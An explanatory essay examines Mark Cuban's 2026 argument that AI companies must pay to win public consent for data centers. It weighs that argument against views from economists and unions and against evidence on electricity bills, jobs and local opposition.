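# Mark Cuban's warning that AI companies must win over everyday workers

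## What Mark Cuban said in June 2026

Mark Cuban is an American entrepreneur who became famous as an investor on the television show *Shark Tank* and as the owner of the Dallas Mavericks, a professional basketball team. On 25 June 2026, he wrote on the social network X that people who fight data center construction are really fighting artificial intelligence and the wealth it is concentrating among a few people. He told AI companies to find out what working people want from them and to pay for it, and warned that otherwise the companies will not get the computing power they need. He was writing about the United States, and most of the evidence for or against his argument is also American.

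Cuban addressed the post to "the big LLMs", meaning the companies that build the leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. His argument also applies to the firms that build and run data centers for these companies, and the term "AI companies" covers both groups.

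### Cuban's career and his stake in AI

Cuban started out with an IT consulting company, MicroSolutions, and made his fortune with Broadcast.com, a media company that Yahoo bought for $5.7 billion in 1999. *Mark Cuban wants to solve wealth inequality* (Pringle, 2026) gives his reported wealth as more than $10 billion and repeats his claim that he gave stock to 330 Broadcast.com employees before the sale and that 300 of them became millionaires. He sold a majority stake in the Mavericks in 2023 and, according to Hong (2026), has since called the decision a mistake. He has also left *Shark Tank* and put more than $100 million into his prescription-drug company, Cost Plus Drugs, according to Semafor's *Mark Cuban's next target* (2026).

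He also owns stakes in several AI companies, which he described in July on the technology podcast All-In, in *Mark Cuban on the AI Bubble* (2026). Lovable lets people without programming skills build software by describing it. Synthesia makes AI video, and Cuban believes he was its first investor, about ten years ago. OpenEvidence answers medical questions. AMI, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, works on "world models", which learn how physical scenes unfold. Matter is launching satellites to gather video for such models.

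So he gains if the public puts up with AI and computing stays cheap. But companies like Lovable are also vulnerable to the big model makers. The podcast's host, Jason Calacanis, recalled people predicting that the leading models would absorb Lovable. Cuban is an AI insider with no particular reason to flatter OpenAI or Google, which probably explains some of the tone of what he wrote.

### Why AI companies need local consent

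A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. A large one uses as much electricity as a city. AI companies need data centers to train a model and to answer every question people ask it. The industry usually measures a company's capacity, the computing power it can use, by the electricity its data centers can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts).

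Adding data center capacity takes permission to build as well as money. In most of the United States, cities and counties control land use through zoning, the rules about what an owner may build where. A data center often does not fit the existing rules for its site, so the developer has to ask a local board to rezone the land or grant a special permit. The board usually holds a public hearing before it votes, and its members may depend on local voters for reelection.

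The site also needs a connection to the electric grid. The utility must determine whether its lines and power plants can handle the new load, and it may have to build a substation or transmission line first. State regulators oversee what most utilities charge, so they help decide how much of that cost other customers pay. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and local governments often reduce the property tax. The computers are the most expensive part of a data center and are replaced every few years, so the owner keeps saving money from a sales tax exemption for as long as legislators leave it in place.

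A developer that loses a vote in one county can try the next one, which limits the power of any single town. State governments are harder to avoid. In November 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott appeared with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, when Google announced plans to invest $40 billion in new data centers in the state. In August 2026, Abbott announced a pause on permits for new data centers until state regulators could audit their effects on the grid, the water supply and nearby communities (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*).

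### The post, claim by claim

Lichtenberg (2026) quoted much of the post the next morning in the Fortune article *Everyone agrees that you hate AI, but only Mark Cuban sees why*. Cuban began by writing that "the fight against data centers has nothing to do with data centers". He said they have become "a proxy for the hate towards AI" and for the way AI concentrates wealth. The rest of his argument depends on this claim.

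Cuban's claim is hard to believe if taken literally, because a building that draws as much power as a city raises real questions for the people next door. But his advice makes sense even if the claim is only partly true, as long as enough of the opposition comes from anger at AI that a developer who fixed every local nuisance would still lose votes. People might bring that anger to zoning hearings because there are no public hearings on language models.

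The proxy claim conflates two things people might hate, the new fortunes and AI itself. People who resent the fortunes might settle for a share of them, but those who object to AI, perhaps because it imitates their work, may not want the money at all. Cuban's proposal would do much more for those who resent the fortunes.

He then told the companies that it is too late to explain why AI is good for humanity. "The big LLMs have lost the PR battle," he wrote, because "they all suck at putting people first". He blamed Silicon Valley's culture, in which every company imagines itself to be "John Galt saving the world". Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, is an inventor who leads the most capable people on strike against a society that lives off their work. In the fight over data centers, perhaps contrary to what Cuban intended, the towns are the ones in the strikers' position,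 because they have something the companies need and refuse to supply it.

Cuban said that instead of offering explanations, executives should tour the towns and cities that AI will disrupt and ask people what they need. "You will need to do what they ask," he wrote. He said this would cost "billions of dollars", which he called "a cost of doing business" when split among the major companies.

Cuban wants towns to choose the causes that companies fund there, a choice companies normally make themselves. He gave no figure more exact than "billions", named no towns and set no deadline. He also did not say who speaks for a town when its mayor and its laid-off workers disagree.

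On the day of the post, Goldman Sachs published an estimate by its economist Joseph Briggs that up to 9% of the American labor force, or roughly 15 million workers, could lose their jobs over about ten years as AI takes over their tasks. If "billions" meant $10 billion, that would be about $670 for each of those workers. A fund of that size could pay for training centers or clinics in many towns, but it could not replace wages. It might not have to, because Briggs expects the job losses to be temporary, with AI creating many more jobs than it destroys over the long term. In that case, the money would only need to help people until they found new work.

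Cuban wanted the companies to treat artists in the same way. He wrote that they should ask working artists and the creative unions in Los Angeles and New York what support would look like to them, and stressed that he did not mean the studios. He also told the companies to stop hiring celebrities to promote AI. That fits the proxy claim fairly well, since paying a film star gives more money to someone who is already rich. Cuban had a public dispute with artists over AI in 2025, so he was not an obvious person to reach out to them.

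Cuban also did not think that spending money on politicians would save the companies. Politicians have good reason to side with angry voters, whoever paid for their last campaign. Texas Governor Abbott's turn against data centers, about six weeks after Cuban's post, looks like an example. *Texas Governor Suddenly Turns on Data Centers as Backlash Grows* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Abbott said in an interview that month that AI companies had "basically dug their own grave". But one governor is weak evidence for a general rule, and Abbott paused permits without banning anything.

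Cuban closed by warning that AI companies will "fall far far short of the capacity" they need unless they "kiss the asses of the people that go to work every day". He gave no figure for the shortfall, so it is unclear exactly what would prove him wrong. A fair test would include projects that companies dropped or delayed because of opposition and exclude those that stalled for lack of electricity, chips or money.

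IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says AI Giants Must 'Kiss the Asses' of Everyday Workers* (2026) also paraphrased the warning more politely, as a need for AI companies to earn everyday workers' trust, and that version circulated too. The difference matters a little because trust would require people to believe what the companies tell them, and Cuban had just dismissed that possibility. He described something closer to a purchase, which workers could agree to while still disliking the companies.

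The post drew more than 700,000 views within hours. Lichtenberg discussed it alongside essays published that day by the economist Paul Krugman and the investor Paul Kedrosky, who also traced the backlash to real grievances. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and some residents replied to Cuban with their own accounts. Five days later Calacanis discussed the post on his other show, This Week in Startups. In *Data centers became the symbol of the wealth gap* (2026), he called for empathy and suggested that companies stop running generators, buy people soundproof windows and give them free electricity. These are sensible offers to people who live beside a data center, but an odd response to Cuban, who had claimed that the fight has nothing to do with data centers.

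### Goodwill as a business input

Cuban's argument works best as a point about costs. His post can read as a scolding, but the argument doesn't depend on the companies feeling guilty. To add capacity, an AI company needs chips, land, electric power and permission to build, and none of these can replace another. A company with a warehouse full of chips and no permit has no more capacity than it had before it bought the chips. When permission is the scarcest input, a dollar spent on winning it adds more capacity than a dollar spent on anything else.

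Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose a company plans ten data centers, expects each to earn $2 billion over its lifetime after all costs, and expects local governments to refuse three of them. The refusals cost it $6 billion in profit. If a community program costing $1 billion turns just one of those refusals into an approval, the company comes out $1 billion ahead. In general, the program pays for itself whenever

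*extra approvals × profit per data center > cost of the program.*

The sums that AI companies already handle support Cuban's argument. *Mark Cuban Warns Hyperscaler Borrowing Could Create A "Debt Bubble"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has announced partnerships to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI labs' building plans. A $5 billion fund for towns would add 1% to that. Cuban has also long believed that generosity is good for business. Writing about taxes in August, he argued that even imperfectly spent tax money is "a value for the community, which can help your business".

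The proxy claim strengthens this case in one respect. A developer could avoid objections to the noise or water use of a particular site by moving to a quieter or wetter place, but would still face anger at AI in general there.

It also creates two difficulties that Cuban did not address. First, the places AI disrupts may not be the places that vote on data centers. A company might pay to help a city that has lost its call centers and still lose a zoning vote in a farming county in another state. The payment would help there only if people who received nothing heard about it and became less opposed. Second, the goodwill would go to AI as a whole. If OpenAI pays and the public warms to AI, Google gets its permits too, so each company does best by letting the others pay. When Cuban described the cost "across the major LLMs," he assumed that all the companies would contribute, but he offered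 no way to make them do so. A developer who buys soundproof windows for the neighbors doesn't have this problem, because the goodwill benefits only that developer's project.

### Whether his other statements fit

Cuban went on talking about AI for the rest of the year, and not all of it sits easily with the June post.

Cuban's views on wealth fit his June warning reasonably well. *Billionaire Mark Cuban says it's 'embarrassing' to not pay employees well* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that in July he said a $20 minimum wage should be standard. In August he proposed higher taxes on any company that does not offer equity to all its employees on terms proportionate to those of its executives, leaving founders aside. He warned then that growing income gaps risk unrest, "the most expensive tax on every business". That month he also attacked a proposed California tax on billionaires. *'Only idiot startup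 founders stay in Cali'* (Hong, 2026) describes the dispute as a rift inside the Democratic Party. A critic could call his opposition to the tax self-serving, but his views form a recognizable position: companies should spread wealth while they are making it, and the state should not go after founders' fortunes later. However, shares in an AI company go to its employees, and most of the people Cuban was worried about in June will never work at one.

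Cuban is more dismissive of fears about job losses than his post might suggest. "All this talk about taking white collar jobs is ridiculous," he said on All-In in July, and he pointed to companies hiring thousands of people just to get AI working for their customers. He mocked a prediction that half of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within two years, which he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. Lichtenberg reports Amodei's forecast as half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within five years, and that deadline has not passed. Cuban's view doesn't contradict his June advice, since a company can sensibly spend money to calm a fear it thinks is exaggerated, especially if its own executives helped spread it.

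His remarks about a bubble are the hardest to reconcile with the post. In June he warned that AI companies would end up with too little capacity, but in July he said that many data centers might be "turned into pickleball courts". He was drawing on the example of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid during the dot-com boom. Much of it sat unused after engineers found ways to send far more data down each fiber. If AI chips and software improve in the same way, companies will need fewer data centers than they are planning. He repeated the worry in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble'* (2026). That month he also said that the big cloud companies "are borrowing more than they're making", while calling himself "the biggest proponent of AI that there is".

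The two warnings can both come true, because a company can be short of capacity in one year and have too much five years later. But the second considerably weakens the first. If some of the planned data centers will turn out to be useless, then some of the refusals do companies no harm, and a company should spend less to avoid them. Cuban may have noticed this himself. In a hard-to-follow passage of the All-In transcript, he seems to suggest that the hatred of data centers could protect companies from committing tens of billions of dollars for ten or twenty years. He added that he might be wrong about overbuilding, because AI that works with video will need so much computing.

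In September, Cuban wrote on X that people's reactions to what they see on social media are a "far greater risk" than swarms of AI agents. TechSpot's *Mark Cuban says social media-fueled AI backlash poses a bigger threat* (2026) collects the posts. He complained that the algorithms were "amplifying the anti AI sentiment far beyond any positive AI sentiment", and that Meta and Google were making money from that hostility and spending it on AI. He was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, which he thinks is impossible.

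Blaming hostile feeds can be consistent with blaming arrogant companies, because an algorithm can amplify a grievance that people already have. Hostile feeds would also mean that few people see an explanation of AI's benefits, which is a reason for such explanations to fail that the June post did not give. But the same feeds would presumably bury the good news about a clinic that OpenAI had paid for, so the money would buy goodwill only in the town that gets the clinic.

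Cuban later warned workers themselves in an interview that the New York Times published on 29 November and that *Billionaire Mark Cuban warns workers who push back on AI* (Burleigh, 2026) covered on 1 December. He said that young people who are comfortable with AI will have more ways to contribute at work. He predicted that if you are "A.I. hesitant", a colleague will get the work done and go home "while you're stuck at the office".

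Burleigh contrasted this with a report by ActivTrak, a company that tracks how people work on their computers. The report compared 10,584 users in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI, and found that time spent rose in every category of work, with email up 104% and chat and messaging up 145%. This is evidence against the expectation that AI will shorten the workday, but it does not quite test Cuban's claim, because he was comparing people who use AI with colleagues who do not, and ActivTrak compared users with their own past. Some of them may have taken on more work or changed jobs in the meantime.

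Cuban's advice to workers doesn't contradict his advice to companies, because the two have different audiences. A worker who cannot stop AI may be wise to learn it, whatever the companies owe to the town. But the November remark brings out an assumption behind the June one. When Cuban told the companies to do what people ask, he seems to have had in mind requests that money can meet. Some people will instead ask for less AI at work, or for no data center at all. If the backlash comes from hatred of AI itself, as Cuban says, quite a lot of people are likely to ask for these things.

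## The view that company goodwill is not enough

AI companies cannot give working people some of what they want. OpenAI could pay for a clinic in a town that has lost its call center, but it could not end most working-age Americans' reliance on employers for health insurance or stop a bank from using software to watch its staff. Several writers and unions that share much of Cuban's diagnosis therefore look to law, bargaining or social insurance for the remedy.

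### Krugman's case against the industry

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Paul Krugman asks why Americans dislike AI when they usually like new technology, a puzzle Cuban passed over. He cites Pew Research Center surveys that found very favorable views of computers in 1999 and, in 2015, that 71% of Americans thought tech companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, that goodwill had gone. Krugman blames social media and the worsening of products people once liked, so he thinks AI reached a public that had already stopped trusting the companies behind it.

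Krugman then argues that the industry itself publicized the harm AI could do. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years, alongside his forecast about entry-level jobs. Krugman thinks executives made such predictions for money, because a technology about to transform the whole economy would attract investors, and businesses afraid of being left behind would hurry to buy it. The executives noticed only later that voters were listening too, and Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since tried to soften what they said.

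The argument is weakest on motive, since an executive who sincerely expected mass unemployment would say the same thing, and arguably should. Krugman (2026) partly conceded this in September in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, when he wrote that people should be "very afraid" of AI models' ability to break into secure computer systems, though he still saw an element of hype in the warnings. But his account of the public's reaction doesn't depend on the motive, because the executives who told people their jobs were going were also selling the replacement.

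Krugman also argues that companies force AI on people. He accepts that many use it willingly, but says employers push staff to use it, partly because investors reward companies that adopt it quickly. He also complains that Google put AI into its search engine without a way to opt out. This grievance is a problem for Cuban's argument, because a fund for someone's town does nothing about a boss who insists on a chatbot, and the person complaining may only want to be able to refuse it.

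Krugman's last complaint, about who gains, is closest to Cuban's. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) imagines AI arriving in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes on high incomes were steeper and the government regulated industry more firmly. He thinks those conditions would have contained most of the damage. Nobody can test that, and automation did eliminate many jobs in those decades, including on the docks. But unions then represented about a third of American workers, against roughly a tenth now, and some used that strength to win a share of the gains. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers mechanize the ports in return for guaranteed pay and an employer-financed retirement fund. The employers paid because they needed the union's agreement, and Cuban says AI companies are in more or less the same position with towns.

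Unlike Cuban, Krugman counts the land, electricity and water that data centers use as a separate reason for the hostility, along with the pollution from those that generate their own power.

### Kedrosky and the cost of losing a job

Lichtenberg summarizes a New York Times essay in which the investor Paul Kedrosky asks why Americans in particular are so gloomy about AI. The essay cites a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries, in which people in nearly every other country viewed AI more favorably than Americans did. Kedrosky thinks American pessimism reflects what happens to people who lose their jobs. The industry tends to blame misinformation, but he argues that pessimism would then vary with the news people follow, their education or their party, and it doesn't.

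A Norwegian who loses a job receives roughly 67% of previous wages while looking for another. The figure is 66% in France and 60% in Germany. An American can lose the income and the whole family's health coverage together. On this view, pessimism about AI is rational even for people who think their own jobs are fairly safe, because the harm they should expect is

*chance of losing the job × cost of losing it.*

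If the cost is much higher in Ohio than in Oslo, the same chance justifies more fear in Ohio.

The percentages match figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, for a single person without children who earned two thirds of the average wage and has been out of work for a year. Voronoi's *Ranking Unemployment Benefits Across the OECD* (2024) puts the United States joint last on this measure, at 9%. But most states stop paying unemployment insurance after about six months, so one year is a harsh point at which to judge the American system. The gap between countries is probably smaller early on for those who qualify. The OECD's *Income support for jobseekers* (2023) gives an average of 74% for low earners after two months across 34 countries, though it also describes American rates as low.

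Many Americans never qualify for unemployment benefits. In 2016, 11% of US jobseekers received them, against around 60% or more in Austria and Germany, according to the OECD's *Benefit Reforms for Inclusive Societies in the United States*. Health coverage is a little more secure than Kedrosky's contrast implies, since some laid-off workers can get Medicaid, public coverage for people on low incomes, or buy a subsidized plan. Still, he is right that losing a job is unusually dangerous in the United States.

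It is much harder to show that this danger causes the pessimism. If it did, people in countries with meager benefits would generally worry more about AI. The Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The table compares some of its highest and lowest results with Voronoi's benefit figures.

| Country | Income kept after a year out of work | Adults more concerned than excited about AI |
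|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | about half |
| South Korea | 23% | 16% |
| Australia | 32% | about half |
| Greece | 47% | about half |
| Italy | 62% | about half |

Italians keep almost seven times as much of their income as Americans do, yet about as many of them are worried. South Koreans are far less worried, even though they have little protection. The OECD found that only around 15% of Korean jobseekers received unemployment benefits in 2019. Five countries from the ends of Pew's range can't show how strongly protection and worry are related across all 25, but Korea and Italy are hard to reconcile with Kedrosky's argument.

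Other English-speaking countries give his argument some support. The polling firm Ipsos found in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* that Canadians, Australians and Britons are also more nervous and less excited about AI than most. All three countries replace relatively little income after a year: 22% in Canada, 32% in Australia and 16% in Britain. But all three have public health insurance, so fear of losing medical coverage can't explain their nervousness. They also share a language with the United States, and get a lot of American news and social media.

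Even a tidier correlation would leave other possible causes. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, agrees that American workers "operate without a net". But in *AI and Jobs*, on his Substack econjared, he also points to the cost of living, AI companies' political spending and Americans' distrust of their government's ability to control the technology. Some evidence supports the distrust explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it, though few countries there have generous unemployment benefits. The National Memo's reprint of Bernstein's post includes Stanford's finding that Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI of any nationality surveyed.

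Kedrosky observes that pessimism is found across party and education lines. Either the labor market or the federal government could produce that pattern, since Americans of every party live under both.

Americans also don't seem especially afraid of losing their jobs. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon reports in *The U.S. really is unlike other rich countries* (HR Law Canada, 2025) that they are no more worried about it than workers in other rich countries. Ipsos found American workers less likely than the global average to expect AI to replace them personally. Kedrosky could answer that his argument is about the consequences of losing a job, and that people can fear an unlikely disaster. But the safety net was also thin in 1999, when Americans were delighted with computers, so it can't have produced the backlash alone. Something else had to make job loss feel more imminent, plausibly the industry's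 own forecasts, which Krugman emphasizes. Dixon's research in Europe fits this explanation, since he found the most worry in countries that had adopted free-market reforms within the previous five years.

A better test would compare Americans with one another. If Kedrosky is right, people who rely on their own employer for health insurance should be gloomier about AI than similar people who get it through a spouse.

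The case for a stronger safety net doesn't depend on the result, because people who lose their jobs need an income whatever is behind the polls. The cost would also be far more than Cuban had in mind. If each of the 15 million workers in Goldman Sachs's estimate earned $50,000 and received half of it for one year, the total would be $375 billion over the decade, before any spending on health care. AI companies might give away a few billion dollars to get their permits, but it is hard to imagine them volunteering hundreds of billions. Bernstein would have the government improve unemployment insurance and consider wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If job losses were large and lasting, he would also consider public jobs programs.

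### What unions ask for

Cuban told AI companies to ask working people what they want. Unions have already published long answers, and money for towns is not prominent in them.

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed statement of this view. The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of unions in the United States, with 65 members. It wants employers to negotiate with workers before introducing new technology and to give notice before AI eliminates jobs. It says workers who lose their jobs should get income support and proper retraining. It also wants employers to get workers' consent before collecting data about them, and to tell them what is collected. Under its proposals, a person would review any automated decision about pay, schedules, discipline, hiring or firing, and the worker could appeal. The federation is particularly worried about surveillance, and describes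 systems that can alert managers when someone says the word "union".

Other unions added to this list in 2026. The American Federation of Teachers, in its *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demands a right for workers to refuse unsafe or untested AI that an employer adopts without consulting them. That would directly address Krugman's complaint about compulsion. The public employees' union AFSCME, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), objects that officials with budget shortfalls are using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services. The Washington State Labor Council states its position in the title of its *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools that Supplement Workers* (2026). The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu takes a similar view in the Goldman Sachs report that Lichtenberg describes. He says the industry could build more tools that make workers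 more useful, and he expects larger net job losses over 10 to 15 years if it doesn't.

Most of these demands fall on employers. If an insurance company replaces its claims staff with a chatbot, the insurer must give notice and bargain, and the chatbot's maker can't do that for it. An AI company could design its products to make surveillance harder, or stop opposing laws that unions want. The Washington council accuses tech billionaires of spending millions to block such laws. Ending that spending would cost the companies nothing up front, and a union might value it more than a training center.

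Unions prefer contracts to promises because contracts are enforceable. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* cites the Culinary Workers Union, which won terms requiring casinos to warn workers before introducing new technology. If an employer breaks a term like that, the union can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator. But about nine in ten American workers have no union. The law professor Anne Lofaso told Bloomberg Government that gains won in contracts tend to create political pressure to extend them to everyone else, but that could take a long time.

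The AFL-CIO says workers want it to take on this role. *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports the federation's polling, in which workers widely supported limits on workplace AI and trusted unions more than either political party to push for protections. The AFL-CIO has an interest in that result, though the result is consistent with the general distrust of government.

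### Why the building trades often want data centers

Unions whose members build data centers tend to see them differently. An electrician's or pipefitter's job on a site ends when the building is finished, so members depend on a steady supply of new projects. Data centers need a lot of wiring, backup power and cooling, and installing these is skilled, well-paid work. Software still can't do physical work such as pulling cable through a ceiling, even if it can do an accountant's job. Large sites also let unions take on apprentices, who learn by working alongside experienced members. Developers sometimes sign a project labor agreement, a contract that sets pay and conditions for everyone on the site before work starts.

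Krugman argues that the AI boom is creating few jobs even in construction, partly because about two thirds of the cost of a large AI campus goes to computers and related equipment. Even if he is right about the national economy, that may matter little to a local union, because the remaining third of a $9 billion project is $3 billion, much of it for the kind of work its members do.

A zoning hearing may have working people on both sides. An electrician gets a year or two of good wages building a data center, while the call center worker whose job it later helps to replace may live in another state and never hear about the vote. Cuban's "people that go to work every day" have different interests, and a company that does what one group asks may anger another.

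The AFL-CIO has to represent both. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists what delegates agreed in June 2026, including mandatory bargaining over technological change, higher taxes on the wealthy and a move toward public health insurance for everyone. Public insurance would deal with half of Kedrosky's problem. The summary lists no call to stop building data centers. The teachers' union, whose members don't build data centers, wants enforceable limits on the centers' emissions and water use but doesn't ask for a halt either.

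### A halt, a tax or a public stake

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on building data centers to give democratic government time to catch up with AI and make sure its benefits reach more than the very rich.

Like Cuban, Sanders relies on the companies' need for permission to build, but he wants Congress to withhold it everywhere until there are national rules. Unlike a single state's moratorium, a national halt would stop developers from moving on to the next county. It would also keep each company from waiting for the others to pay, because the law would bind all of them.

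Construction workers would bear much of the immediate harm from a halt, however, and companies could build data centers abroad. Existing data centers would keep running, so employers could keep replacing staff with the AI they already have. A halt is most useful as a way to force a bargain, so its value depends on Congress agreeing on terms for lifting it. Without that agreement, electricians would lose work with very little benefit to call center staff.

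Others would let construction continue and take a share of the proceeds. The teachers' union proposes a "tech tax" on AI profits, large automation systems and data center operations to fund schools, retraining, pensions, health care and housing, among other things. It also wants workers to have ownership and a say in how companies distribute the gains. The government could also hold shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. Alaska similarly invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend.

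If Cuban is right about a bubble, the choice between giving the public shares in AI companies and taxing the electricity that data centers use matters. Shares would give the public a large return if the companies became very profitable and perhaps nothing if they collapsed. The tax would raise money even from a company making losses, as long as its machines stayed on. It would also make computing more expensive, and customers would pay some of that cost.

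### Speed and permanence

Cuban's best reply would be that companies can act faster than Congress. Unions have sought the PRO Act, a bill to make organizing easier, since 2019, and delegates at the June convention were still calling for its passage. A company's board could approve a fund for towns within months. Someone who loses a job this winter can't wait for a bill that might pass in 2029. Cuban could make this argument and still support legislation, which his own proposal to tax companies that don't share equity with employees would require.

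A company can withdraw a voluntary gift, and it is most likely to do so when money is short. If the AI boom ended badly, the companies would cut their community programs just as construction crews and their own staff were losing work. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, pays out more in a downturn. A town also loses most of its bargaining power once it has granted the permit and the building is up, so it has good reason to distrust a program the company can cancel the following year.

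Companies can commit themselves legally without waiting for Congress. The casinos agreed in an ordinary union contract to give notice of new technology, and a developer can sign a binding agreement with a town before the zoning vote. The developer would probably promise less in that agreement than in a press release, because it would have to pay for what it promised.

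## The views that the trouble is local harm or misinformation

Some residents found Cuban's post insulting because they objected to what data centers would do to their towns, and he had said the fight had nothing to do with data centers. Gary Marcus partly sided with them, replying that some people do hate the noise and the bills, but that data centers have also become a proxy.

Cuban answered by bringing up the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidized chip factories in the United States. Those factories also use a lot of water and electricity, so if towns accept them and refuse data centers, something else must be bothering people. That could be jobs rather than AI. A large chip factory employs thousands of people permanently, while a typical data center employs about 50, so a town with no opinion about AI could sensibly welcome the factory and turn down the data center.

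### Noise, land, secrecy and jobs

A data center's cooling fans run day and night, and its backup generators, which usually burn diesel, need regular testing. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026) describes a constant hum and generator noise near homes in West Jordan, Utah. One homeowner, Susan Jurges, told reporter Samantha Moilanen that the first thing she lost was her view of the Oquirrh Mountains. In The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026), people who live near data centers say a constant low-frequency vibration is ruining their health and homes. These are residents' own accounts, so they don't establish how common the problem is or whether the vibration makes anyone ill, though even a few dozen angry neighbors can fill a zoning hearing.

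Some projects are also enormous. In Box Elder County, Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary, who appeared with Cuban on *Shark Tank*, planned a data center campus called Stratos on 40,000 acres, or about 62 square miles. *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the campus would use more electricity than the whole state does. The county commissioners approved it unanimously in May. Five residents are suing because they say they were not adequately consulted, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

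Developers often add to this kind of resentment by asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. A company may have a fair reason to hide its plans, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. But residents may then learn who wants to build, and how much water and power the project needs, only shortly before the vote, which leaves them little time to ask for better terms.

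The complaint about jobs is largely correct. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a George Mason University policy brief, reports the findings of JLARC, the Virginia legislature's nonpartisan research commission. A site can employ up to about 1,500 people during construction, which takes 12 to 18 months per building. A typical finished building employs about 50, roughly half of them contract workers. Across Virginia, the industry supported about 74,000 jobs a year, 59,000 of them in construction. Those construction jobs can last for years if developers keep starting new projects, which benefits the building trades but prolongs the truck traffic for neighbors.

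### What data centers do to electricity bills

Electricity bills are the hardest complaint to judge, because the evidence up to 2024 suggests that data centers made household electricity slightly cheaper. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, that added up to rates about 6% lower for the average customer. A utility has to recover the cost of its power lines and plants from its customers, whether or not they use all the capacity. A large new customer spreads those fixed costs over more electricity, so the average price can fall.

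Simply comparing states would be misleading, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore predicted data center growth from the length of the interstate highways that the government planned for each state in 1947. They assumed that, after allowing for population and the size of the economy, the highway plan could affect today's electricity prices only through data centers. This is a strong assumption, since highway length may be related to other things that affect the cost of power, such as how spread out a state's towns are. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, though the result passes a statistical test designed for weak predictors.

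Latitude Media says a bigger limitation is that the study stops before the boom of 2025 and 2026. Household rates rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and there is much less spare capacity now. Latitude Media also notes that two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research group that belongs to utilities.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, shows what can happen when spare capacity runs out. It holds auctions to set what it pays power plants for promising to be available in a future year. When expected demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for almost all the capacity PJM buys, not only for the part that data centers need. The grid's independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to data centers, Utility Dive (2026) reports.

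In the first seven months of 2026, this added $10.48 to the wholesale price of each megawatt-hour, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed the cost on evenly. The monitor's figure includes data centers that are only forecast, so families are already paying more because of some that may never open. If Cuban is right about a bubble, some of that money will have been wasted.

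A data center can pay for its own power lines and still increase its neighbors' bills, because its demand raises the price of electricity for everyone. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if Texas accommodated 371 announced projects by 2030. Household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in one representative case, and higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase. The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers. These figures may be too high, since developers will probably not build all 371 projects. Still, the results suggest that a promise to pay for grid connections would cover less than half of the increase.

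The people who pay for new power lines may not live near a data center. Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp (2026), says that customers there are bearing $2 billion of the cost, although the state has almost no data centers to help pay it. Those customers have a real grievance about data centers, but they can't express it in a zoning vote.

### Loudoun County, Virginia

Loudoun County, outside Washington, D.C., has more than 250 data centers and claims the world's highest concentration of them, so if growth wins people over, it should have done so there.

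The financial benefits are large. Data centers generate almost half of the county's property tax revenue, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, and Henrico Citizen reports a projection of $1.3 billion in data center revenue for 2027. The county has used the money for schools and services while cutting taxes. It lowered its property tax rate from $1.145 per $100 of property value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, Columbia Gorge News reports. On a house assessed at $700,000, the lower rate saves the owner $2,380 a year. Data centers may not account for the whole cut, because counties can also lower their rates when house prices rise.

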